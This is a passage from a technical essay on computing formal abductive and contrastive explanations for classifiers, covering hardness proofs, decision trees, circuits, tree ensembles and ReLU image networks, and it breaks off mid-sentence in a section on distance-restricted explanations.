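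That argument needs many classes, but the problem is already hard with three. Deciding whether exactly k of n given positive whole numbers add up to A is NP-complete. To encode this problem, each number aᵢ becomes a feature with a loss of aᵢ against the first rival and M − aᵢ against the second, where M is at least as large as every number. The thresholds are set so that the losses in S must total at least A for the first rival and kM − A for the second. Adding the two conditions gives |S| × M ≥ kM, so S needs at least k features. A set of exactly k features meets both conditions exactly when its numbers add up to A. An algorithm that found a smallest AXp in polynomial time would therefore also solve the original problem in polynomial time. With a fixed number of classes, the difficulty depends on weights with many digits, because dynamic programming is fast when the weights are small whole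 numbers.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) encounter the same constraints in *FAME* when they use linear bounds to explain neural networks. They also describe the problem as NP-hard for more than two classes.

### Contributions that aren't straight lines

The sorting proof does not require a contribution to be proportional to the feature's value. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends it to generalized additive models, in which each gᵢ can be any function of one feature. In such a model, both very low and very high blood pressure could raise the predicted risk. To compute the losses, the algorithm needs only the lowest and highest values of each function. For smooth curves made of cubic pieces, a formula gives these values. For a feature with only a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all.

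If each gᵢ is a neural network or a set of boosted trees of a continuous feature, finding its lowest value can be hard. Testing whether a set of features is sufficient is then co-NP-complete, even though the model is still a sum. Dividing each feature's range into a small, fixed number of intervals and giving the model only the interval makes the test easy again.

Bassan and colleagues also remark that their results extend to more than two classes. This is true for testing whether a set of features is an explanation, but the reductions above show that it is false for finding a smallest explanation, unless P = NP.

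The sorting method requires features that can vary independently. If a constraint links two features, as in Cooper and Amgoud's setting, their worst values may never occur together, so the chosen set may be larger than necessary.

### Speed in practice

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and listed up to a million AXps for each of 94,174 instances. This took 0.23 seconds per instance on average and never more than 12 seconds. The number of AXps per instance ranged from one to at least a million and averaged about 29,000, with counts capped at a million.

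The researchers compared their program with the earlier method of Shih and colleagues, which first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram. Within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, the earlier method could compile only 9 of the 37 classifiers. Even on those nine, it took between 4 and 20 times as long to list the explanations, not counting compilation time. The comparison put the earlier method at some disadvantage, because its software accepts only yes/no features and the researchers had to turn each category into a separate feature. But the resources it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so failures on larger models are no surprise.

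They also checked how often Anchor and SHAP chose the features that appear in the most AXps. Most explanations included at least one of these features, but more than 2,000 of Anchor's included none. I think this is weaker evidence against Anchor than the tests on monotonic models, because a rule made of other features can still be sufficient. For a linear model, adding up the losses of the features in the rule would show whether it is.

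Fernandes and Rocha tested a harder case, in which a linear model abstains if its score lies between two thresholds. To explain an abstention, a set of features must keep the score both above the lower threshold and below the upper one. With these two constraints, finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard, as it is with three classes, so they used an integer programming solver. Its average time per abstention ranged from 1.5 to 167 milliseconds across ten datasets. An earlier method, which guarantees only subset-minimal explanations, took between 0.24 and 65 seconds.

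The slowest of these cases was an image classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s using 784 pixels. The researchers explained its output for 41 digits, including three on which it abstained. When it chose a digit, finding a smallest explanation took an average of 23 milliseconds. The guarantee covers every possible setting of the pixels outside the explanation, from black to white. Kelly and Chockler's condition doesn't exclude all image classifiers, because an image classifier can be linear. This one was right about 90% of the time when it wasn't allowed to abstain.

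## Models that are neither monotonic nor linear: decision trees, circuits and tree ensembles

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, write that both kinds of formal explanation "require a model to be monotonic or linear to be effectively computable". They cite the 2021 paper by Marques-Silva and colleagues on monotonic classifiers for this requirement. They conclude that such explanations don't suit image classifiers.

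That paper proves that monotonicity is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Its theorems on finding an AXp or a CXp assume that the classifier is monotonic, so they imply nothing about other classifiers. In their introduction, Marques-Silva and colleagues mention polynomial-time algorithms for other models, including some related to the restricted logical languages used to represent knowledge.

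Decision trees are a counterexample to the claim if "effectively computable" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Random forests are also a counterexample if it means that a computer can find explanations in practice, although explaining them is hard in the worst case. Both counterexamples assume white-box access. An auditor with only black-box access and many free features does need some restriction on the model.

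### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. Every input follows one path to a leaf, so we can answer the worst-case query by examining only the paths that end in another class. If a path requires a value that a fixed feature doesn't have, no completion can follow it. Otherwise some completion can, because the free features can take whatever values the path requires. A set S is therefore sufficient exactly when every path to another class conflicts with the instance on at least one feature in S.

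The exclusive-or classifier returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. Reversing the scale of a feature can't make it monotonic. Such reversals make every two-class linear classifier monotonic, so exclusive-or isn't linear either. But a tree with three tests and four leaves computes it. For the instance (0, 1), which has class 1, the paths are:

| Path | Class | Features that conflict with the instance |
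|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | x₂ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1 | none |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0 | x₁ |

Two paths lead to class 0. Only x₂ blocks one of them and only x₁ blocks the other, so the AXp is {x₁, x₂}.

The same method works for any decision tree. On a tree with 50 features and 1,000 leaves, the deletion algorithm runs 50 queries and checks at most 50,000 paths.

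The last column also gives the contrastive explanations (CXps). Moving the instance onto a path to another class requires changing exactly the features that conflict with that path. The CXps are therefore the minimal sets among the conflict sets for those paths, here {x₁} and {x₂}. A tree can't have more CXps than leaves, so an algorithm can list them all in polynomial time.

### Redundant features on a path

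In a decision tree, the features on the path that an instance follows form a sufficient set, because any input that agrees with the instance on them follows the same path. People often treat this path as the explanation, but the set may be far from minimal. Marques-Silva argues that even models considered interpretable, such as decision trees, can give arbitrarily redundant explanations.

For example, a bank might block a card payment if it shows any of 20 warning signs. A tree can check the signs one after another and block the payment at the first one it finds. If a payment shows only the twentieth sign, its path contains 19 negative answers and one positive one. But the twentieth sign alone is enough to block the payment, so it is an AXp, and the other 19 features on the path are redundant.

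Reordering the tests doesn't solve this problem. Any tree for this rule has to check all 20 signs before it clears a payment, so a payment that shows only the last sign on that path has a one-feature explanation but a path of 20 tests.

An AXp can also include a feature that isn't on the path. Suppose a library lends laptops to members who have no unpaid fines, and to non-members who have paid a deposit. A tree tests membership first, then fines for members and the deposit for non-members. For a member who has no fines and has also paid a deposit, the path tests only membership and fines. Those two features form an AXp, but so do fines and the deposit, because anyone with no fines and a paid deposit can borrow a laptop, whether or not they are a member. An algorithm that starts from the path and only removes features cannot find the second AXp.

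### Decision graphs

Exclusive-or extends to any number of features as the classifier that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one feature changes the class, so every path in a decision tree for this function has to test all the features. With 100 features, the tree needs 2¹⁰⁰ leaves.

A decision graph is like a decision tree, except that different branches can lead to the same node. Here it only needs to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so it needs one node for the first feature and two for each of the others, or 199 in total. An algorithm can answer the worst-case query by deleting every branch that conflicts with a fixed feature, then checking whether a leaf with another class is still reachable from the root. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

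The method works only if the conditions along each path are consistent. Otherwise the search might follow the branch for x₁ = 0 at one node and the branch for x₁ = 1 further down, which no input can do. Izza and colleagues exclude such paths in their definition of a decision graph. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), whose features are all 0 or 1, has no such paths because every path tests the features in the same order, each at most once.

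### Circuits that can count

A circuit combines feature values with "and", "or" and "not" gates. The library's rule, with M for membership, F for no unpaid fines and D for a deposit, is the circuit

(M ∧ F) ∨ (¬M ∧ D)

This classifier isn't monotonic, however each feature's values are ordered. Membership helps someone who has no fines and hasn't paid a deposit, but it hurts someone who has unpaid fines and has paid a deposit.

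The circuit belongs to a family called d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. Its members apply "not" only to single features and meet two more conditions:

- **Decomposable:** the inputs of an "and" gate have no features in common.
- **Deterministic:** the inputs of an "or" gate are never true at the same time.

These conditions make conditioning and model counting fast. Conditioning replaces the fixed features with their values, and model counting finds how many completions make the circuit true. Decomposability lets an algorithm multiply the counts at each "and" gate, and determinism lets it add them at each "or" gate without counting any completion twice. If one input of an "or" gate mentions fewer features than the other, the algorithm doubles that input's count for each missing feature.

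Take again the member who has no fines and has paid a deposit. To test whether {F, D} is sufficient, conditioning reduces the circuit to M ∨ ¬M. Each half has one solution, so both completions receive class 1 and the set is sufficient. To test {F} alone, conditioning gives

M ∨ (¬M ∧ D)

The left half has two solutions, because D can take either value, and the right half has one. So three of the four completions are solutions. The fourth, a non-member who hasn't paid a deposit, is not, so {F} isn't sufficient.

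If the instance has class 0, a set is sufficient when the count is zero. This is easy to test even without determinism, since an algorithm only has to check whether any solution exists. But explaining class 1 can be hard without determinism, because the family then includes every disjunction of terms, and deciding whether such a formula is always true is co-NP-complete.

Every OBDD is a sentential decision diagram (SDD), and every SDD is a d-DNNF, so the counting method covers all three. The counts also give the share of completions that receive each class. Izza and colleagues use these counts to find locally minimal probabilistic explanations for these circuits in polynomial time.

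### The price of compiling

Developers rarely train circuits directly, so using these methods usually requires converting, or compiling, a trained model into a circuit. Shih and colleagues compile Bayesian network classifiers into ordered decision diagrams, which generalise OBDDs to features with more than two values.

The algorithm builds the diagram one feature at a time. Fixing the values of some features leaves a smaller classifier over the remaining features. The algorithm merges two branches if their smaller classifiers make the same decision on every input.

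For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes/no features, the number of nodes in the diagram grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). Shih and colleagues also compile latent-tree classifiers, which place hidden variables between the class and the features, so the features need not be independent within a class. For these, the bound is proportional to 2^(3n/4). With 40 features, 2^(n/2) is about one million and 2^(3n/4) is about one billion.

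In practice, a diagram can have far fewer nodes than the classifier has possible inputs. The congressional voting classifier has 65,536 possible inputs, but its diagram has only 630 nodes. For four datasets with 15 to 22 features, computing the PI-explanations of an instance from the compiled diagram took about 0.02 seconds on average.

Shih and colleagues prove that compiling a classifier into an OBDD is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers. They start from the NP-complete problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number aᵢ becomes a feature that contributes aᵢ to the score if it is 1 and −aᵢ if it is 0, so an equal division exists exactly when some input scores 0. Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the score, so exactly half of all inputs have a positive score if no input scores 0, and fewer than half do otherwise. An OBDD makes it easy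 to count the positive inputs, so a fast compiler would give a fast way to solve the division problem.

However, sorting finds a smallest explanation for a two-class naive Bayes classifier in log-linear time. Compiling a classifier into a diagram can therefore be much harder than explaining its predictions, because the diagram also supports counting, which computing an ordinary AXp doesn't require.

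### Functions that are easy in one direction

Trees, graphs and circuits make the query easy to compute because of how they represent a function. Some functions also have properties other than monotonicity and linearity that make it easy. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) cites two papers by Marques-Silva and Martin Cooper on which classifiers have tractable explanations, along with polynomial-time results for decision graphs, d-DNNF circuits, nearest-neighbour classifiers and trees that test several features at once.

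For some classifiers, the difficulty of computing an explanation depends on which class is being explained. Suppose a company assigns each employee to one of two offices, and a classifier flags any plan that separates more than t pairs of close collaborators. With two employees who work closely together and t = 0, this is exclusive-or, which isn't monotonic. Larger versions generally aren't monotonic either, because moving someone to the other office can unite them with some collaborators and separate them from others.

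To explain why the classifier flagged a plan, an algorithm fixes some employees' offices and looks for the arrangement of the others that separates the fewest pairs. This is a minimum-cut problem, solvable in polynomial time. If the minimum is above t, the fixed employees form a sufficient set.

To explain why the classifier didn't flag a plan, the algorithm must find the arrangement that separates the most pairs. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A plan that puts everyone in the same office separates no pairs, and the empty set is an AXp for it exactly when no arrangement separates more than t pairs. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding AXps of unflagged plans would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

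### Random forests and decision lists

A random forest consists of many decision trees and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Checking one tree is easy, but a counterexample for a forest must be a single input that produces enough votes for another class across all the trees. The trees share features, so a value that changes one tree's vote may prevent another's from changing.

A forest can represent any formula in conjunctive normal form. Each clause becomes a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true. If there are m clauses, adding m − 1 trees that always vote 0 means that class 1 wins only if every clause is true. For example, exclusive-or has the formula

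(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

This takes two trees for the clauses and one that always votes 0.

A decision list can represent the same formula even more directly. For each clause, it has a rule that returns 0 if the clause is false, and its last rule returns 1 otherwise.

The hardness proof for arbitrary classifiers turned a formula ψ into the classifier ψ ∨ y. If ψ is in conjunctive normal form, adding y to each clause gives ψ ∨ y in the same form, so forests and decision lists can both represent this classifier. Finding an AXp is therefore hard for both families.

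Converting the model into a single decision tree would make the query easy, but the tree could be enormous. The visa system with 20 requirements and two possible documents for each needs only 21 rules as a decision list, but more than a million leaves as a decision tree. This is because the 2²⁰ applicants who submit exactly one document for each requirement must all reach different leaves. If two of them reached the same leaf, the path to it couldn't include a test for either document for a requirement on which they differ, so the tree would also approve someone who had submitted neither.

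For a forest with few trees, an algorithm can try every combination of one leaf per tree and check whether some input can reach all the leaves in the combination. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations. A hundred such trees have 10²⁰⁰, so researchers use solvers instead.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, credits Izza and Marques-Silva with a 2021 encoding of random forests that needs only a SAT solver. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, describe the usual form of such encodings, which adds one variable per tree to record its vote. For the exclusive-or forest, the variables are

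a₁ ↔ (x₁ ∨ x₂), a₂ ↔ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), a₃ ↔ false

The instance (0, 1) receives two votes for class 1. To test whether {x₁} is sufficient, the solver keeps x₁ at 0 and looks for an input with at most one vote:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1

Setting x₂ to 0 makes a₁ false and leaves one vote for class 1, so the class changes and {x₁} isn't sufficient. The extra variables keep the formula small, because without them a formula in conjunctive normal form would need exponential size to express a majority vote.

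### Boosted trees

In a boosted-tree model, each tree outputs a number instead of a vote. With two classes, the model adds up the numbers and returns the positive class if the total is above 0. In the following example, the model predicts whether a plant will thrive:

| Tree | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright spot | +3 |
| 1 | shady spot | −1 |
| 2 | bright spot, daily watering | +1 |
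| 2 | bright spot, weekly watering | −2 |
| 2 | shady spot, daily watering | +2 |
| 2 | shady spot, weekly watering | +4 |
| 3 | hardy species | +1 |
| 3 | delicate species | −2 |

The model isn't monotonic, because a delicate plant does best with daily watering in a bright spot but best with weekly watering in the shade. For a hardy plant in a bright spot with daily watering, the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the model predicts "thrives".

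{species} is sufficient, because the lowest total that a hardy plant can have is 2. A quicker test adds up the worst output of each tree taken separately, which gives −1 − 2 + 1 = −2. No plant can have this total, because tree 1 gives −1 only in the shade and tree 2 gives −2 only in a bright spot.

The quick test never wrongly accepts a set, because the true total can't be lower than the sum of the worst outputs. It can therefore produce a sufficient set in polynomial time, but the set may not be minimal. If the deletion algorithm used only this test and tried the features in the order light, watering and species, it would return {watering, species}. An exact test would then remove watering.

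One exact test uses an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), which combines SAT solving with other kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes an encoding in which each path becomes a statement linking its conditions to the output of its tree. For the plant model, one of the statements is

(bright ∧ weekly) → o₂ = −2

where o₂ is the output of tree 2. The solver then looks for a hardy plant with o₁ + o₂ + o₃ ≤ 0 and finds none.

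Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, found that the linear constraints in such encodings make it harder for solvers to handle large models. They used MaxSAT instead, in which some clauses must be true and the others have weights, and the solver maximises the total weight of the weighted clauses that are true. The mandatory clauses describe the trees and the fixed features, and the weights come from the outputs at the leaves. The solver finds the completion that most favours another class, rather than checking whether any completion reaches one. If even that completion keeps the original class, the set of fixed features is sufficient.

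### How well this works in practice

Marques-Silva reports in his 2022 survey that formal explanations of random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. In his 2026 paper, he writes that careful encodings and fast MaxSAT solvers have made it possible to explain fairly complex tree ensembles, even though finding one explanation is computationally hard. He helped develop these methods, but Ji and Darwiche, who take a different approach, also describe SAT and MaxSAT encodings as the state of the art in the number of trees they can handle.

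Ji and Darwiche compile forests into circuits instead. They begin with a sorting network, which is a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two values in order. For values of 0 and 1, the larger is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". If the inputs are the trees' votes, the network moves all the 1s to the front, so its k-th output is 1 exactly when at least k trees vote for the class. With 128 trees, their type of network needs 1,471 comparators.

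This circuit is compact, but it doesn't allow cheap queries, so Ji and Darwiche convert it into a decision graph that does. The conversion makes their approach more expensive than a SAT encoding, but it gives them a formula that contains all the explanations of a decision. For Susan, the overweight patient with blood type A, the formula is

55 or over ∧ (type A ∨ overweight)

Its prime implicants are her two AXps, {age, blood type} and {age, weight}. It also gives her CXps, {age} and {blood type, weight}. A user who wants one explanation has little reason to do this conversion, but it can be worthwhile for someone who wants the full list.

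Researchers have also used solvers for harder questions about tree ensembles. Marques-Silva cites MaxSAT methods for finding smallest contrastive explanations (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*) and most general explanations (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025, *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*). Deciding whether a feature appears in any AXp of a random forest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Marques-Silva reports that calling a SAT solver repeatedly is orders of magnitude faster for this problem than giving the whole problem to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas.

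Marques-Silva also cites a 2025 case study in which he, Xuanxiang Huang and Yacine Izza found bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available tool for formal explanations.

Large ensembles remain difficult to explain formally. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) identify the limited scalability of automated reasoning as the drawback of formal explanations, and address it by using a different model. Rule ensembles combine if-then rules instead of whole trees, and their simpler structure allows an encoding based on SAT and constraints on weighted sums of yes/no variables. In experiments on tabular and image datasets, this approach significantly outperformed the best MaxSAT method for tree ensembles. Since the comparison involves two types of model, it doesn't show that tree ensembles have become easier to explain. But rule ensembles don't have to be monotonic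 or linear, so the image experiments are further evidence against Kelly and Chockler's requirement. These experiments don't show whether the requirement holds for deep networks such as ResNet50, which Kelly and Chockler used in their own experiments.

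## Why deep image classifiers are out of reach of the full guarantee

The full guarantee of an abductive explanation covers every value of the free pixels, and current methods can't provide it for a network like ResNet50. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that provably minimal explanations are difficult to compute beyond small networks with tens of units, even under a weaker guarantee that covers only limited changes to each free pixel.

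Four separate obstacles prevent deep image classifiers from getting the full guarantee. Only one, the hardness of the worst-case query, is a theorem. The other three rest on arguments and measurements, and one of those three would remain even if computers were infinitely fast.

### Brighter pixels don't point to a class

The test with two evaluations works only if raising a feature's value never lowers the class. A simple argument shows that a good photo classifier can't have this property. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and take three photos:

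- an underexposed photo of a cat, with every pixel below 80
- a photo of a dog, with every pixel between 90 and 160
- an overexposed photo of a cat, with every pixel above 170

Every pixel in the dog photo is brighter than the same pixel in the first cat photo and darker than in the second. A monotonic classifier must therefore give the dog photo a class between those of the two cat photos, so if it classifies both of them as "cat", it also classifies the dog as "cat". Changing the order of the classes doesn't help, and neither does reversing the scale of every pixel, because the dog photo's pixel values still lie between those of the two cat photos.

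Reversing the scale of only some pixels doesn't make the classifier monotonic either. We can see an object's outline whether the object is lighter or darker than its background. A classifier that responds to both kinds of contrast between two neighbouring pixels computes exclusive-or, which no reversal can make monotonic.

Three images like these would prove that a particular network isn't monotonic. Kelly and Chockler define monotonicity in terms of feature values, but their evidence that image classifiers lack it is a ladybug image whose class changes when more of its pixels are revealed. That example concerns a different property, although their conclusion is also correct for brightness. However, the lack of monotonicity rules out only one fast test, and decision trees, which don't have to be monotonic either, are easy to explain.

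### Each unit can double the number of cases

Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If we knew the state of every unit, the network would reduce to a linear function and the worst-case query would be easy, but changing the free pixels can switch units on and off.

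Take a network with two pixels, p and q, whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. It has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(p − q), h₂ = ReLU(q − p)

The network reports an edge if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5, which means that the two pixels differ by more than 0.5. In the instance, both pixels are 0.5, so the class is "no edge". To test whether {p} is sufficient, we fix p at 0.5 and go through the possible states of the units:

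| h₁ | h₂ | Values of q | h₁ + h₂ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | below 0.5 | 0.5 − q | 0.5 |
| off | on | above 0.5 | q − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | off | exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | | |

The sum never exceeds 0.5, so {p} is sufficient. As with boosted trees, a quicker check that adds up each unit's worst-case output would miss this, because it gives a total of 1 even though the two units are never on together.

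A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of states, though many may be impossible. For example, we could add a third unit, ReLU(p + q − 1), that responds to overall brightness. With p fixed at 0.5, it switches on exactly when h₂ does, so only three of the eight combinations can occur. Solvers save time by ruling out impossible combinations early, but no known method always avoids an exponential search.

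Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a proof that this kind of query is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. To show that the query is hard, both papers translate Boolean formulas into networks. A compact version of this construction turns each variable into a pixel x between 0 and 1, and ¬x into 1 − x. The network then adds up two kinds of terms:

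- A clause such as x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)). If the pixels are all 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false.
- Each pixel also contributes ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which is its distance from ½. This term reaches its maximum of ½ only if the pixel is exactly 0 or 1.

With m clauses and k pixels, the total can't exceed m + k/2. It reaches this limit exactly when every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network returns class 1 if the total reaches the limit and class 0 otherwise. An image whose pixels are all ½ gets class 0, because its pixel terms are all 0. The empty set is sufficient for this image exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast method for answering the worst-case query would also solve the satisfiability problem fast.

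The error in the original proof is in the second kind of term. Katz and colleagues used a similar term to force each pixel close to 0 or 1, but the condition they placed on it also allowed values such as 0.5.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the query is already hard for networks as simple as this one, which has one hidden layer and one output. They also show that it takes polynomial time if the number of units is bounded, because an algorithm can try every combination of the units' states and solve a linear program for each. The hardness therefore comes from the number of units, not the number of pixels. With 20 units, there are at most about a million combinations, however large the image is.

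Like the hardness results for other families of classifiers, this theorem concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex still proved several safety properties, and often had to split on only about 10% of the units to settle the states of all the others.

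Reluplex's running time depended heavily on how much the inputs could change. For one input to one of the networks, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in each feature would alter the network's advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A wider range lets more units switch between active and inactive, and the full guarantee allows the widest possible range.

Other restrictions on the network can make exact answers feasible. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) considers networks whose inputs and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. Each unit is then a Boolean function. The method compiles each unit into a decision diagram, combines the diagrams into a circuit for the whole network, and compiles that circuit into an SDD, on which the worst-case query is fast. It works for networks with hundreds of features, and the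 paper uses it to study classifiers of handwritten digits. Compilation can still take exponential time, and the guarantee covers only images whose pixels are all pure black or white.

### The first attempt, in 2019

Ignatiev and colleagues computed the first abductive explanations of neural networks by translating each network into a mixed integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets an output y, a shortfall s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1. For the unit h₁ in the edge example, the constraints are:

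p − q = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
z = 0 → s = 0
z = 1 → y = 0

If z is 0, the unit is on and outputs p − q. If z is 1, the unit is off and outputs 0, and s is how far the sum falls below 0. A solver can then answer worst-case queries about the network.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. The researchers first explained predictions on tabular datasets with between 9 and 32 features. The table gives averages for five of them:

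| Dataset | Features | AXp size | Time | Smallest AXp size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 0.41 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 s | 7.89 | 5.14 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 s | not finished | over the limit |

The time limit for explaining a whole dataset was 30 minutes. Across all the tabular datasets, a subset-minimal explanation contained 60.5% of the features on average. A smallest explanation had only one or two fewer features on average, and took much longer to find on some datasets.

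The researchers then trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, using 784-pixel greyscale images from MNIST, a standard dataset. Finding one explanation took 52.86 seconds on average. The SMT solvers they also tried found no explanation within an hour, and no solver found a smallest explanation in that time.

These experiments are direct evidence against Kelly and Chockler's claim, because they produced explanations with the full guarantee for image classifiers without requiring the networks to be monotonic or linear. But they show little about deep networks, because the networks tested were small. De Palma and colleagues work with an MNIST network that has about 230,000 ReLU units, more than 10,000 times as many as the largest network in these experiments.

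Some earlier evidence suggested that general-purpose solvers would struggle with larger networks. Katz and colleagues had given a similar encoding of their 300-unit networks to Gurobi, a commercial solver. It solved only three of eight simple queries within four hours each, while Reluplex, a specialised solver, solved all eight. Ignatiev and colleagues expected solvers like Reluplex to make larger networks feasible, and their slides list better scalability as future work. Three years later, Izza and colleagues still wrote that formal explainability does not scale in practice for neural networks.

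### Thousands of queries that depend on each other

The deletion algorithm runs one query per pixel. That makes 784 queries for an image of 28 by 28 pixels and 50,176 for one of 224 by 224, a common input size for networks such as ResNet50.

Even a large number of queries is manageable if each one is fast. In the 2019 experiments, a query took about 0.07 seconds on average, and at that speed the 50,176 queries for the large image would take less than an hour. If each query took a minute, the small image would take 13 hours and the large one five weeks.

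Using more computers doesn't solve this, because the queries depend on each other. As Boumazouza and colleagues point out, two features can each be irrelevant on their own and still change the class together. In the edge example, we can free either p or q while the other stays fixed, but if both are free, an edge can appear. An algorithm therefore can't test all the pixels separately and free every one that passes.

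Testing pixels in blocks helps little when the explanation contains hundreds of pixels. Another option is to treat each group of pixels as a single feature. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, would turn 50,176 pixels into 196 groups. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) compares separate pixels with groups, with a limit of one hour per task. On MNIST, only 16% of the tasks finished with separate pixels, and the average running time was 3,264.5 seconds. With groups, every task finished, in 115.3 seconds on average. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, every task finished either way, and grouping saved only about 20 seconds. Grouping also makes explanations less precise, because a whole group has to stay in the explanation if any part of it is needed.

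This obstacle comes from the algorithms people use to find explanations. Checking a known explanation takes only a single query, plus one counterexample for each pixel in it.

### Explanations that contain most of the image

Suppose a photo shows a cat in its left half, and we fix only those pixels. The right half could then contain a dog, a page of text, random noise, or a pattern designed to fool the network. If any of these changes the predicted class, the left half isn't sufficient, however clearly it shows a cat.

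Small effects can also add up and make explanations long. Suppose an image classifier is linear, "cat" leads the only other class by 100 points, and each of the 50,176 pixels could reduce that lead by 0.1. Freeing 1,000 pixels would be enough to eliminate the lead, so every AXp has to contain about 98% of the image. An algorithm could find one almost instantly by sorting the pixels by how much each could reduce the lead, but no better algorithm or faster computer could make it shorter.

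The 2019 experiments measured how large explanations actually were for small networks. The average size of an explanation ranged from 46.4% to 80.3% of the pixels, with a mean of 63.92%, or about 501 of the 784 pixels.

Explanations this large don't have to look like the digit. When Ignatiev and colleagues tested the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the algorithm freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. When they started with pixels far from the centre, the explanation was concentrated in the middle. Both were correct, but none of the explanations for a 1 followed its shape. Some ways of writing a 3 cover the whole area of a 1, so the bright pixels of the 1 aren't enough to rule out a 3. The explanation also needs pixels that are dark in the 1 but would be bright in a 3.

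These networks had at most 20 hidden units and only two classes, so we can't infer from them how large a deep network's explanations would be. For a much larger network, De Palma and colleagues show an explanation that covers a large part of the image, even though each free pixel could change by at most 0.25. But some pixels are in the explanation only because the solver ran out of time before determining whether they could be freed.

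For tabular data, one remedy is to exclude impossible inputs with constraints, such as the rule that husbands are married. For photos, the constraint would have to separate realistic images from unrealistic ones, and nobody knows how to write such a rule. Even with that rule, the cat photo with a dog in its right half would still be a possible input, because a realistic photo can show both animals.

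### Would a monotonic image network help?

A developer could make an image network monotonic on purpose. For a ReLU network with two classes and one output score, it is enough to prohibit negative weights. Finding an explanation for a 224 by 224 pixel image would then require at most 100,352 evaluations and no solver. At a thousand evaluations per second, this would take less than two minutes.

Making the network monotonic would reduce its accuracy. Any monotonic classifier, however it is trained, must misclassify at least one of the three photos in the example with the cats and the dog.

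In tabular data, each feature has the same meaning in every row, so a bank can decide in advance that a higher income should never count against an applicant. But a given pixel may show a cat's ear in one photo and the sky in another, so there is no reason why making it brighter should always favour the same class. Marques-Silva and colleagues mention comprehensive efforts to train monotonic classifiers, but better training can't create a consistent relationship between a pixel's brightness and the class if the data has none.

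Monotonicity may still suit a few narrow image tasks. If a classifier only has to detect a bright object in a dark sky, more light always counts as more evidence for the object, and the two-evaluation test would work at any resolution.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by using an ordinary network to score a photo for visible traits, such as whiskers and pointed ears, and a monotonic classifier to make the decision from those scores. The fast algorithms could then explain the decision in terms of the traits, for example by proving that the scores for whiskers and ears are enough for "cat". But a guarantee about the pixels would still require a solver to analyse the network that produces the scores.

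## Formal explanations of image networks under bounded pixel changes

Formal explanations can feasibly be computed for larger image networks if each free pixel can change only slightly. These are called distance-restricted explanations, and their guarantee covers only inputs within a stated distance of the instance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, computed them for networks with several hundred ReLU units, while methods for the full guarantee could then handle only a few tens.

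### Each query becomes a robustness check

Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest change that a free pixel can make. A set S of pixels is sufficient within distance ε if

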